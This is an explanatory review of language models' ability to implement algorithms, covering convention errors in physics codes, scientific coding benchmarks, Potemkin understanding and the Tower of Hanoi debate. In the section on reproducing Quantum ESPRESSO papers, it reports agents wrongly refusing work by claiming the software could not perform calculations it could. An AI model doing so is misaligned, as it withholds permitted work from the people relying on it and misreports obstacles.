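# How well language models implement algorithms: knowing the theory and using it correctly in new applications

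## What is the difference between knowing an algorithm and using it correctly?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text and code on request. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing something, such as the shortest route between two towns or the angle at which a neutron leaves a nucleus. An implementation is a program that carries out the algorithm for a particular task. A model can often state an algorithm, derive its mathematics and write the textbook version, but still write a wrong program when the setting is unfamiliar.

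One algorithm may have thousands of implementations, and they can produce different outputs. Programmers therefore choose a reference implementation, a program they accept as correct, and compare the output of the others with its output. Researchers who study language models use the same idea in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Much of the scoring consists of comparing a model's program or its output with a reference.

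Many models now work as coding agents, which can run programs, read the results and revise their code before submitting it. If a program crashes, the agent can use the error message to fix the code. Mistakes that make a program print a wrong number without crashing are more likely to remain, because they produce no error message.

### Five abilities under one name

"Knowing an algorithm" can refer to at least five distinct abilities. The Euclidean algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers (the largest number that divides both), is simple enough to illustrate each one separately.

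1. Stating it. Divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder. Then divide the smaller number by that remainder, and go on in this way until the remainder is zero. The last divisor is the answer.
2. Deriving its mathematics. Any number that divides both $a$ and $b$ also divides $a - qb$, and any number that divides both $b$ and $a - qb$ also divides $a$. Each step therefore leaves the common divisors as they were, while the numbers shrink, so the procedure has to stop.
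3. Writing the standard program, a loop of three or four lines that appears in countless textbooks.
4. Carrying out the steps by hand. For 948 and 462: $948 = 2 \times 462 + 24$, then $462 = 19 \times 24 + 6$, then $24 = 4 \times 6$ with nothing left over, so the answer is 6.
5. Fitting it to a new problem, with the right conventions, parameters and limits.

Even here the fitting can go wrong. Suppose a program uses the loop to simplify the fraction −18/12. The remainder of −18 divided by 12 is −6 in C but 6 in Python, so the same textbook loop returns −6 in C and 6 in Python. The C program then turns the fraction into 3/−2, with a negative denominator that later code may not expect. The method works for whole numbers, but if the Python loop is given the decimals 0.3 and 0.1, rounding errors make it return a number around $10^{-17}$ when the sensible answer would be 0.1. Someone could recite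 the algorithm and prove it correct without having thought about either case.

People who can explain an algorithm can usually use it too, so a teacher who hears a good explanation expects a good program. This inference is less safe with language models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that flawlessly explained how to compare two decimal numbers but could not reliably compare them.

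In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* from knowing *how*, and cognitive scientists, as *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) recounts, later recast the pair as declarative and procedural knowledge. A tennis player can learn from a book how a serve should go, but only practice makes the serve fast and accurate. Ryle's distinction describes the difference between stating an algorithm's steps and carrying them out. It describes fitting a method to a new problem less well, because the difficulty there is often noticing that two facts from different places conflict.

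Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, proposed a finer scale, with the Euclidean algorithm as one of their two test cases. The lowest level is getting the right answer for a small input, and the next levels are showing the steps and writing the code. Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could do all of this. The higher levels require reasoning, with questions such as which number below 55 makes the algorithm take the most steps when paired with 55, or whether doubling one of the inputs always lengthens the calculation. These questions are good tests of whether someone understands the algorithm itself, but not of whether they can still apply it correctly within a larger problem whose units, signs and definitions come from elsewhere.

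### One radius, two formulas

Nuclear physics provides an example of this. When physicists fire neutrons at a nucleus, they want to predict how many will bounce off at each angle. Tracking every proton and neutron in the target is usually impractical, so they replace the nucleus with an optical potential, a formula for its overall effect on the incoming particle. One part of the formula describes how the particle's path bends, and another accounts for particles lost to other reactions.

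Koning and Delaroche published a widely used potential of this sort. Pruitt, Escher and Rahman (2022), in *Uncertainty-quantified phenomenological optical potentials for single-nucleon scattering*, restate its definition. The strength of the potential falls off with the distance $r$ from the centre as

$$f(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(r-R)/a}}$$

where $a$ sets the thickness of the surface and $R$ is the radius, the distance at which the potential has dropped to half its full depth. The radius grows with the cube root of the number of protons and neutrons in the target, $A_t$:

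$$R = r_0 A_t^{1/3}$$

To turn a potential into a prediction, physicists need a program that solves the equations of scattering, and FRESCO is an established one. Its user supplies $r_0$ in an input file and the program works out $R$. According to the manual page FRESCO's *&POT potential namelists*, it does so by a different rule, which also counts the particles in the projectile, $A_p$:

$$R = r_0 (A_p^{1/3} + A_t^{1/3})$$

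This is a sensible rule for two sizeable nuclei, which begin to touch when their centres are as far apart as both radii together. For the Koning-Delaroche potential it is wrong. A neutron has $A_p = 1$ and zirconium-90 has $A_t = 90$, whose cube root is 4.481, so the radius that FRESCO computes exceeds the intended one by a factor of

$$\frac{1 + 4.481}{4.481} = 1.22$$

The potential has several components, each with its own radius, and all the radii come out 22% too large. For the main component, Pruitt and colleagues' parameters give $r_0 = 1.3039 - 0.4054/4.481 = 1.213$ femtometres (1 fm = $10^{-15}$ metres). The rest follows from the formulas above.

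| Neutron on zirconium-90, main component | Koning-Delaroche rule | FRESCO's rule with $A_p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Factor that multiplies $r_0$ | 4.481 | 5.481 |
| Radius $R$ | 5.44 fm | 6.65 fm |
| Share of the full depth at 6 fm from the centre | 30% | 73% |

Nothing in the output reveals this error. FRESCO solves the equations for a radius of 6.65 fm just as it does for 5.44 fm. By the Koning-Delaroche formula, 6.65 fm is the radius of a nucleus with about 158 protons and neutrons, so the calculation is reasonable for a nucleus of that size but not for zirconium-90. *FUSION* (Lei, 2026), which presents tested instructions for agents that run nuclear-physics programs, uses this case to show that when a general-purpose assistant writes the input file, the program can print a smooth curve of scattering against angle with no warning that the input is wrong.

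Setting the projectile's number to 0 in the input file is enough to remove the extra term. This looks odd, since a neutron counts as one particle, and the manual mentions that entering the true numbers lets the program display some additional values about deformed nuclei. Only someone who knows that FRESCO uses the entry to convert radii, and remembers how Koning and Delaroche defined theirs, has a reason to enter zero. The agent in the run that Lei recorded did so. The 22% is therefore the size of the possible error, and the example doesn't show how often models make it.

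A standard correction factor would not help either, because the size of the error depends on the target nucleus. Koning and Delaroche intended their potential for nuclei with a total of 24 to 209 protons and neutrons. For an incoming neutron, the same mistake makes the radius 35% too large for the lightest of these nuclei and 17% too large for the heaviest.

### Conventions and silent errors

Both radius formulas are correct textbook knowledge, but they follow different conventions. A convention is a choice of definition, unit, sign, index or scaling that a formula depends on and that differs between sources. The mistake is combining a number from one source with a rule from another.

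Using an algorithm correctly includes giving its inputs in the right units. LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, lets the user choose a system of units, and the one named "metal" measures speed in ångströms per picosecond. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) reports that models frequently set a projectile's speed to 2000 without converting it, apparently meaning metres per second. One ångström per picosecond is 100 metres per second, so the projectile would move 100 times too fast.

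Sometimes the source leaves the choice open. Natural nickel is a mixture of isotopes, and Pruitt and colleagues note that Koning and Delaroche did not discuss which value of $A_t$ to use for such a target. The most common isotope has 58 protons and neutrons, while the average over the mixture is 58.76. The difference is slight, but readers of the original paper have to choose a value, and even careful readers could choose differently.

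Experts who write test problems also make mistakes with conventions. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of a scientific programming benchmark, found 177 defects that required knowledge of physics or mathematics to detect. In 77 of them, the reference answer depended on a convention the task didn't specify, so a correct program could fail. In another 33, the reference answer was wrong, in one case because of a sign error in a rotation formula.

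A silent error lets a program run to the end and print plausible but wrong results. Convention errors are only one source of silent errors. A newcomer who sets up a simulation of coupled heat, flow and chemical reactions has to choose the equations, the way space is divided into cells, the solver settings and the boundary conditions. According to *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), any of these choices can produce a simulation that runs without error but implements the wrong physics. *PRBench* (2026) describes agents whose code superficially matches a named algorithm, although they have not established that it is scientifically correct.

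Silent errors, where the code runs but solves the wrong problem, can be common. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 220 simulation requests for MOOSE, a widely used platform for solving the equations of heat, flow and mechanics. Each request came with an input file written by an expert. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote their own input files, and the researchers compared the equations in the two versions item by item. Of the models' files that ran to completion, between 39% and 56% departed from what the request called for. In a subset that the researchers solved in full, 56 of the 63 files with such departures gave a solution more than 1% away from the expert's.

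The newer GPT-6 Sol did no better, with violations in 68% of the files that ran. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and GPT-6 Sol had its reasoning effort set to none, so the figures don't measure what a coding agent achieves with time to check its work. They do show that running successfully is weak evidence that a file is correct. The expert files also needed correcting, and one revision changed 38 terms in 34 of them.

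### Why scientific code is a hard case

Anyone can check that 6 divides 948 and 462, or that a sorted list is in order. Software testers judge a program's output against a source of right answers, called the oracle. For much everyday software, a person can act as the oracle or write down the expected results beforehand.

Scientific software may have no source of correct outputs to test against. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviewed 62 studies, all from before 2013, and found several reasons. Scientists write some programs to find answers that nobody has yet. Some models of nature are too uncertain for any single output to count as correct. Where an approximate answer exists, it is hard to say how close a program's output should be to it. This "oracle problem" still motivates *BioTester*, a recent framework for testing bioinformatics software.

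The zirconium calculation has all of these features. The request in Lei's recorded run was for neutrons at 50 million electronvolts (MeV), but EXFOR, a library of measured reaction data, has no measurement of that scattering at that energy. The agent could only compare its method with experiments at two other energies. Its predictions averaged 0.929 of the measured values at 24 MeV and 0.995 at 55 MeV. So a calculation with the right radius can still be 7% off, because the potential is itself an approximation.

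Results also vary with the choice of potential. When Pruitt and colleagues calculated how often molybdenum-95 captures a neutron, the Koning-Delaroche potential and an older rival gave results that differed by 20–30% over much of the energy range, and by a factor of two to three at the lowest energies. A physicist who sees a 25% discrepancy may reasonably attribute it to the potential without suspecting an error in the input file.

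A reference implementation is of limited use here. FRESCO had no bug and did what its manual describes. Lei had two other programs solve the same zirconium problem, and all three agreed to about one part in ten million. But Lei notes that such agreement tests only whether the programs are solving the same problem. They would also have agreed if all three had been given the same wrong radius.

People made silent errors long before language models wrote any code. The cases collected by Kanewala and Bieman include seismic programs that lost precision through off-by-one errors and scientists who had to retract published papers because of software faults. Other scientists thought they needed to change their physics model or develop a new algorithm, and only later discovered that the problem was a small fault in the code.

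## What can current models implement well?

The best current models write correct code for nearly every step of a research calculation when given the relevant science and a precise specification. The best models of two years ago failed at most of these steps. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao et al., 2024) measured this with problems taken mainly from scripts that scientists had written for their own research. Scientists seldom publish such scripts, so models had probably seen few of them in training.

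### SciCode

SciCode has 80 main problems from 16 fields, including optics, quantum chemistry and ecology. Scientists split these into 338 subproblems. For each subproblem, the model writes one Python function. The instructions specify the function's inputs and outputs, and the testers can add a background text by a scientist that explains the theory and gives the formulas.

A subproblem counts as solved if the function passes its tests. Some tests compare its output with a reference implementation's, and others check it against established science. For example, a simulation of the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, must show the switch between the magnetic and non-magnetic states near the temperature that theory predicts.

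A main problem counts as solved only if all its functions are correct and work together, which is much harder than getting a single function right. If errors are independent, a model that writes each function correctly 90% of the time will get all four right in only about 66% of four-function problems.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the ten models that Tian and colleagues tested on the SciCode benchmark in 2024. Without background text, and building on its own earlier functions whether or not they were right, it solved 26.0% of the subproblems but only three of the 65 main problems used for testing (4.6%). With the background text, it solved 35.4% of the subproblems and 12.3% of the main problems. By January 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview led the SciCode leaderboard with 7.7% of the main problems and 28.5% of the subproblems, the latter only slightly above Claude's 26.0%.

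Scores later rose and then levelled off. In July 2026 the strongest models scored about 60% on a public leaderboard, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56%, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. These scores are the percentage of subproblems solved, according to Epoch AI, a research group that also publishes them.

The tests themselves caused much of this plateau. *SciCode-Verified*, the audit that found so many unstated conventions, lists 262 corrected defects, 192 of which could make a correct program fail. They affected 58 of the 64 main problems in the corrected version, which omits a 65th problem because it had no unique answer. One test required a relative accuracy of $10^{-15}$, finer than standard computer arithmetic can guarantee, so every correct program failed it.

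They then ran twelve models on both versions in June and July 2026. The table gives the results for five of them.

| Model | Original, main problems | Corrected, subproblems | Corrected, main problems | Corrected, main problems, no background text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.4% | 98.3% | 92.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 95.1% | 90.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 51.6% |
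| Claude Fable 5 | 23.4% | 89.5% | 81.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.0% | 92.3% | 78.1% | 57.8% |

Progress since 2024 explains only part of the rise from 12.3% to 92.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not among the twelve models, but would probably also have gained from the corrections. In the newer runs, later steps could call the reference versions of earlier functions, while the 2024 models had to use their own. Only the auditors reviewed their corrections. Still, the tasks include serious numerical methods, such as estimating the energy of a helium atom by random sampling, and a model that passes nearly all of them can implement such methods.

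The auditors often fixed a problem by stating the convention used in its reference answer. A high score on the corrected version therefore shows that a model can implement a method once someone else has specified the conventions. In the zirconium calculation, the hard part was noticing that two sources used different conventions.

Models also rely heavily on the background text. GPT-5.5 solved 90.6% of the main problems with it and 65.6% without it, and the scores of the four other models that the auditors tested both ways dropped by 20 to 36 percentage points. One problem concerns a row of tiny particles held by laser light. Without the background text, the models had to derive the system's Hamiltonian, the formula for its energy, and three of them got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the optical trap, Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled it, and GPT-5.5 omitted a shift in the particles'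 frequencies. All three got it right when they were given the derivation.

### Terminal-Bench-Science

The best models have little room to improve on the corrected version of SciCode, which tests single functions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* no longer includes SciCode among the tests in the company's index of model ability. The list now includes Terminal-Bench-Science, which gives coding agents longer scientific tasks.

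Terminal-Bench, a project that develops tests for agents, released the first version of a benchmark with researchers at Stanford University in August 2026. Scientists and other contributors submitted 920 proposals, of which 70 became tasks. In one task, the agent writes a program that generates three-dimensional shapes of a molecule within limits on its distances and angles. In another, it follows an expert's written protocol to work out from satellite images how 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drained. Hidden tests grade the files the agent submits. Each model attempts every task three times, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed.

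When Terminal-Bench-Science launched, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0%. Newer models more than doubled that score within two months. *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026) reported Anthropic's own figures on September 1. The leaderboard in *Terminal-Bench-Science*, from Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark with a grant, includes two stronger models released later that month.

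| Model | Released in 2026 | Leaderboard of Snorkel AI | Anthropic's figures, from Buntz |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 68.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 63.3% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 40.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 21.4% | 24.7% |

The two figures for Fable 5.1 differ by 12.6 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Chance is unlikely to explain this, given standard errors of about 3.5 to 4.5 points, especially as each other model's two figures nearly agree. The cause may be the settings or the harness, the software that gives a model tools, limits and rules for submitting its work.

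The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Reviewers rejected tasks that leading models already solved easily, and they calibrated the first version against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore scored 22.4% on tasks the organisers selected for difficulty, and it would presumably do better on a random sample of scientists' work. Later models may also have an advantage, since nobody removed the tasks that are easy for them in particular.

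GPT-6 Astra's results range by field from 59% in the physical sciences to 80% in the mathematical sciences, with 17 tasks in each. One of the mathematical tasks is to prove an inequality in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An agent can therefore find out whether its proof is valid before submitting it, but it has no comparable check when analysing satellite images.

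### Reproducing published physics

Scientists often use established software instead of writing everything themselves. Many calculate the properties of crystals with Quantum ESPRESSO, a set of programs for density functional theory, which uses quantum mechanics to work out how electrons behave in a material. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce 111 published papers that relied on this software. The study dates from April 2026, so the model is several generations old.

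A new agent worked on each paper, with a flexible limit of two to four hours. It read the whole text, listed the results it would try to reproduce, wrote the input files, ran the calculations and compared its numbers with the published ones.

The comparison covered 571 numerical claims. The agents came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of them and within 10% for 83.2%, and the median deviation was 0.9%. They did best on the lattice constant, the size of a crystal's repeating unit, where 62 of 63 values were within 5%. They also managed longer, multi-step calculations. For a family of nickel compounds, one agent calculated how strongly electrons hop between neighbouring sites and came within 1.1% of the paper's figure.

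Some of the larger deviations may be errors in the papers. One paper reported an energy-level splitting of 571 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) in tungsten disulfide. The agent got 429 meV, and the experimental values are 400 to 410 meV. The agent matched the same paper to within 2% for a related material, molybdenum disulfide, so its method was probably sound. Without being asked, the agents raised substantive concerns about the methods of 47 papers. Of their 88 objections, 85 came only after they ran a calculation.

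These agents had some advantages that a scientist working on a new problem would lack. Each agent decided which of a paper's claims it could attempt, and Huang graded only those. The agents could also see the published values, so they could recognise a bad result and look for the cause. Quantum ESPRESSO supplied the algorithms, whereas agents in PRBench write the code for a paper's method themselves. The study shows that a model can choose suitable settings for mature software and run it correctly most of the time when it can compare its results with the right answer.

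In early runs, the agents often gave up too soon, saying that Quantum ESPRESSO could not do a calculation when it could. Huang tested a remedy on 15 papers, with the same model and computing resources as before. The agents received two short text files, one on the software's commands and one on choosing pseudopotentials, which are simplified stand-ins for an atom's nucleus and inner electrons. A new rule required them to consult the files before saying that something was impossible.

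The false refusals stopped, and the agents attempted to calculate phonons, the vibrations of a crystal, for five papers instead of three. Huang concludes that the model already had the ability and that the files only stopped it from refusing. This is plausible, because two short files could hardly teach a model to calculate phonons. But Huang added the files and the rule together, so the rule alone might have prevented many of the refusals.

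### A new algorithm for an old problem

People had already worked out the methods discussed so far. In November 2026, a model supplied the main ideas for a new one. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) presents the algorithm, which solves a problem that had been open for decades.

Suppose an electricity company wants to connect a group of towns and knows what each possible cable would cost. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that links all the towns. If there are three towns and the possible cables cost 3, 4 and 5, the company needs only the first two. In larger networks too, the company can leave out the most expensive cable in any loop.

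A standard textbook method sorts the cables by cost and goes through them from the cheapest up, adding each one that does not close a loop. Sorting $m$ cables takes about $m \log_2 m$ comparisons, or roughly 20 per cable for a million cables. Computer scientists wanted a linear-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows only in proportion to $m$. The number of steps cannot grow more slowly than that, because any algorithm has to look at every cable.

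They had come close in three ways, which lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe. In 1995, Karger, Klein and Tarjan found an algorithm that takes linear time on average but makes random choices. In 2000, Chazelle published a deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices. It takes on the order of $m\,\alpha(m,n)$ steps, where $n$ is the number of towns and $\alpha$ is a function that grows so slowly it stays below 5 for any network that could exist. In 2002, Pettie and Ramachandran described a deterministic algorithm that is as fast as any can be, up to a constant factor, but they could not determine how fast that is.

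Khanna, Putterman and Song's new algorithm is proven to run in linear time and is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices. The advance is theoretical, since $\alpha$ was already so small that network planning won't become noticeably faster. If the new algorithm uses the costs only by comparing them with each other, as Pettie and Ramachandran's does, then the older algorithm must also run in linear time.

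OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", according to the three researchers, who verified, simplified and clarified what the model had found. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted their statement on his blog that month. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others, also acknowledges help from GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra with some of its proofs. Its shortest-path results come with files for checking them in Lean.

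A model that can do this can do much more than recite textbooks. But the problem has a complete mathematical definition, with no units, input files or conventions from other people's software. A model may be better at inventing an algorithm under those conditions than at fitting a known one into a nuclear-physics program.

### What the scores leave out

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that benchmark scores overstate what models can do at work, because most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade, many compare models with earlier models instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Their employer, Epoch AI, therefore gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, the two highest-scoring models,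 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the successors of those two. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But when Epoch graded their work by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

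An overall index can hide such differences because it averages over different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index scores of the previous pair, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who needed a program written would have chosen the wrong model by its overall score. Even a breakdown by subject would not predict a 17-point gap at work, because much of that work is hard to grade automatically.

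None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation and cover much more than programming, so the 17 points don't measure how well the two models implement algorithms. But they do reflect judgments that SciCode doesn't require, because its instructions specify which function to write and its tests determine whether the function is right. When a scientist hands over a whole project, the model has to decide much of what to write and whether it is right.

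## Can models apply and carry out procedures that they explain correctly?

In 2024 and 2025, when researchers ran most of the controlled tests, models often failed to apply procedures that they could explain correctly. They defined concepts correctly and then misjudged examples of them. Models that could write a correct program for a puzzle made wrong moves when they tried to solve it themselves. Scores on SciCode or Terminal-Bench-Science can't reveal these gaps, because testers grade only the finished work. Researchers have to ask the same model both to explain a concept or procedure and to apply it.

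### Five levels of understanding an algorithm

Reid and Vempala's scale defines understanding by what someone can do with an algorithm, so a tester can check each level with a question. They illustrate the differences between levels with examples for the Euclidean algorithm.

1. Execution: getting the right answer for small inputs, such as 24 and 15.
2. Step-by-step evaluation: also listing the steps that lead to the answer.
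3. Representation: writing code or instructions that work for every input.
4. Exemplification and explanation: finding an input that makes the algorithm behave in a given way, or explaining the algorithm to a particular audience. The number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55 is 34, which needs eight divisions.
5. Extrapolation and counterfactual reasoning: working out what happens when someone changes the algorithm or its input. Doubling the larger number doesn't always lengthen the calculation, since 3 and 2 take two divisions but 6 and 2 take only one.

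The last two levels each have a mathematical version and a verbal one. Reid and Vempala wrote questions for all five levels and graded each answer from 0 to 2. Their second test case was the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the largest flow that a network of pipes or cables can carry between two points. The algorithm repeatedly looks for a path with spare capacity and sends as much flow as possible along it.

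They gave the questions to students in algorithms courses and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Of the 34 students who took part, they analysed the answers of the 23 who said they understood the algorithm and had answered at least half of the questions. The students' average score fell with each level, and the ten doctoral students did better than the 13 undergraduates on levels 4 and 5. Both results are what one would expect if the scale measures depth of understanding. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students, with a clear gap only on level 5, and outscored the undergraduates on levels 3, 4 and 5. GPT-4o did about as well as GPT-4, and both beat GPT-3.5 on every question.

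All three models were nearly perfect at filling in the missing part of a program but made more mistakes when they had to work through an example. The students, in contrast, were better at working through examples than at writing code.

In one question, students and GPT models had to give a network on which the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm uses exactly six paths. Six of the nine students who got this question gave the easy answer, six separate routes side by side, and the other three left it blank. None of the GPT models' networks needed six paths, and all the examples that Reid and Vempala reviewed were too small to allow more than five.

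The models also tried to disprove a true statement about the greatest common divisor of three numbers. GPT-3.5 offered 8, 12 and 6 as a counterexample, calculated that both sides of the equation equal 2, and still called the statement false. GPT-4 and GPT-4o acknowledged that their counterexamples failed but kept producing more, in some cases until the text became nonsense.

The comparison between people and models is rough because it included only 23 students, some of whom may have been tired when they reached the last questions. Reid and Vempala decline to conclude that GPT-4 understands the algorithms better than undergraduates do.

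### Potemkin understanding

Exams for people work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake whenever they write one, so a single question can expose the misunderstanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* whether this reasoning also applies to models.

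They define $X$ as the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function $f: X \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. People can hold only some of the conceivable interpretations, and these make up the set $F_h$.

A keystone set $S$ is a smallest possible set of test items that only a person with the correct interpretation can get entirely right:

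$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every item in $S$ right but its interpretation $f$ still differs from the correct one, $f^*$. Each item outside $S$ that it gets wrong is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. An exam written for people is also a valid test of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people can. Otherwise, a model may pass the exam without having grasped the concept.

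To test whether models can apply concepts that they explain correctly, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. For each concept, the models also had to classify examples as genuine or not, generate examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples to make them valid or invalid.

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is based on the share of wrong answers about concepts that a model had defined correctly. For classification, where random guessing would be right half the time, the rate is twice this share, so a rate of 1 is equivalent to guessing.

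| Task | Potemkin rate, all seven models | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

Only the classification rate needs halving to undo the doubling. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger, and halves all three rates. But when Gemini 2.0 generated game-theory examples, its rate was 1.00 with a standard error of zero. That fits a model that failed every time. It could not be a doubled 50%, because the standard error would then be above zero.

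None of the 32 concepts is an algorithm. The game-theory tasks come closest, because the models had to build payoff tables that a program could check. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed to generate a valid example of any concept they had defined correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed for 22% of those it had defined correctly. Because the prompts set extra conditions, some of these failures may be errors in handling the numbers rather than misunderstandings of the concept. One prompt asked for a three-by-three table with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing) and sometimes also ruled out repeated numbers.

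Mancoridis and colleagues also describe one model's combination of right and wrong answers as "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". They support this with selected examples of odd mistakes, but they did not give the three tasks to people. The LessWrong post points out that students can memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not convince a teacher that they understand it until they have applied it a few times. But when the researchers added correctly classified examples to the keystone, the models did only slightly better on further examples.

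Two other facts count against the claim. For the psychological biases, the researchers took the majority view of three psychologists as the right answer, which allows for experts disagreeing about a case even after reading the definition. All the students in Reid and Vempala's study said they understood the algorithm, but many then did poorly on the harder questions. People probably make such mistakes less often than these models did, but nobody measured the difference.

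In another test, which needs no comparison with people, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked the same models in a separate conversation whether each one was an example of it. Without the doubling that the paper applies to its scores, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%. So GPT-4o was not simply applying the concepts in a consistent but mistaken way. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, reasoning models that write out long intermediate steps before they answer, contradicted themselves in about 2% and 1.5% of cases.

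Reasoning did not help in another such test, in which models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong by this measure 33% of the time and GPT-4o's 23%. Part of the difference might be due to o3-mini grading more strictly, because the instructions told the grader to accept only answers whose reasoning was completely correct, and a stricter grader would disagree with itself more often.

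The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Someone would have to repeat the tests on models from late 2026 to learn whether the rates still hold.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the $n-1$ back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then $M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1$, which gives

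$$M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. The procedure is the same for any number of disks, so the puzzle measures how long someone can follow it without making a mistake.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues asked reasoning models to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without running any code in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They analysed 25 answers per model for each number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their success rate dropped to almost zero with more.

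The researchers then added the recursive procedure to the prompt as pseudocode, but the models still failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers had expected the pseudocode to help, since following a procedure should take much less work than finding one.

Critics objected that the models already knew this famous procedure, so supplying it would change little. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue pieces on a line swap sides. Supplying an algorithm did not help there either. However, the algorithm they supplied tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have to search for the solution. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the ability to carry out known steps.

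Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models had run into limits on answer length. Models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a move takes about ten tokens. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.

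This objection is right about the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks from the revised version of their paper. But it doesn't explain the failures at eight to ten disks. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 of 1,023, long before the model ran out of space. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limits and suggests that models stop their answers too early, but making a wrong move is a different failure from stopping early.

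Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the same objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. It still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks, so the length of a single answer was not the only obstacle. However, the model still had to get all 255 moves right to solve the eight-disk puzzle.

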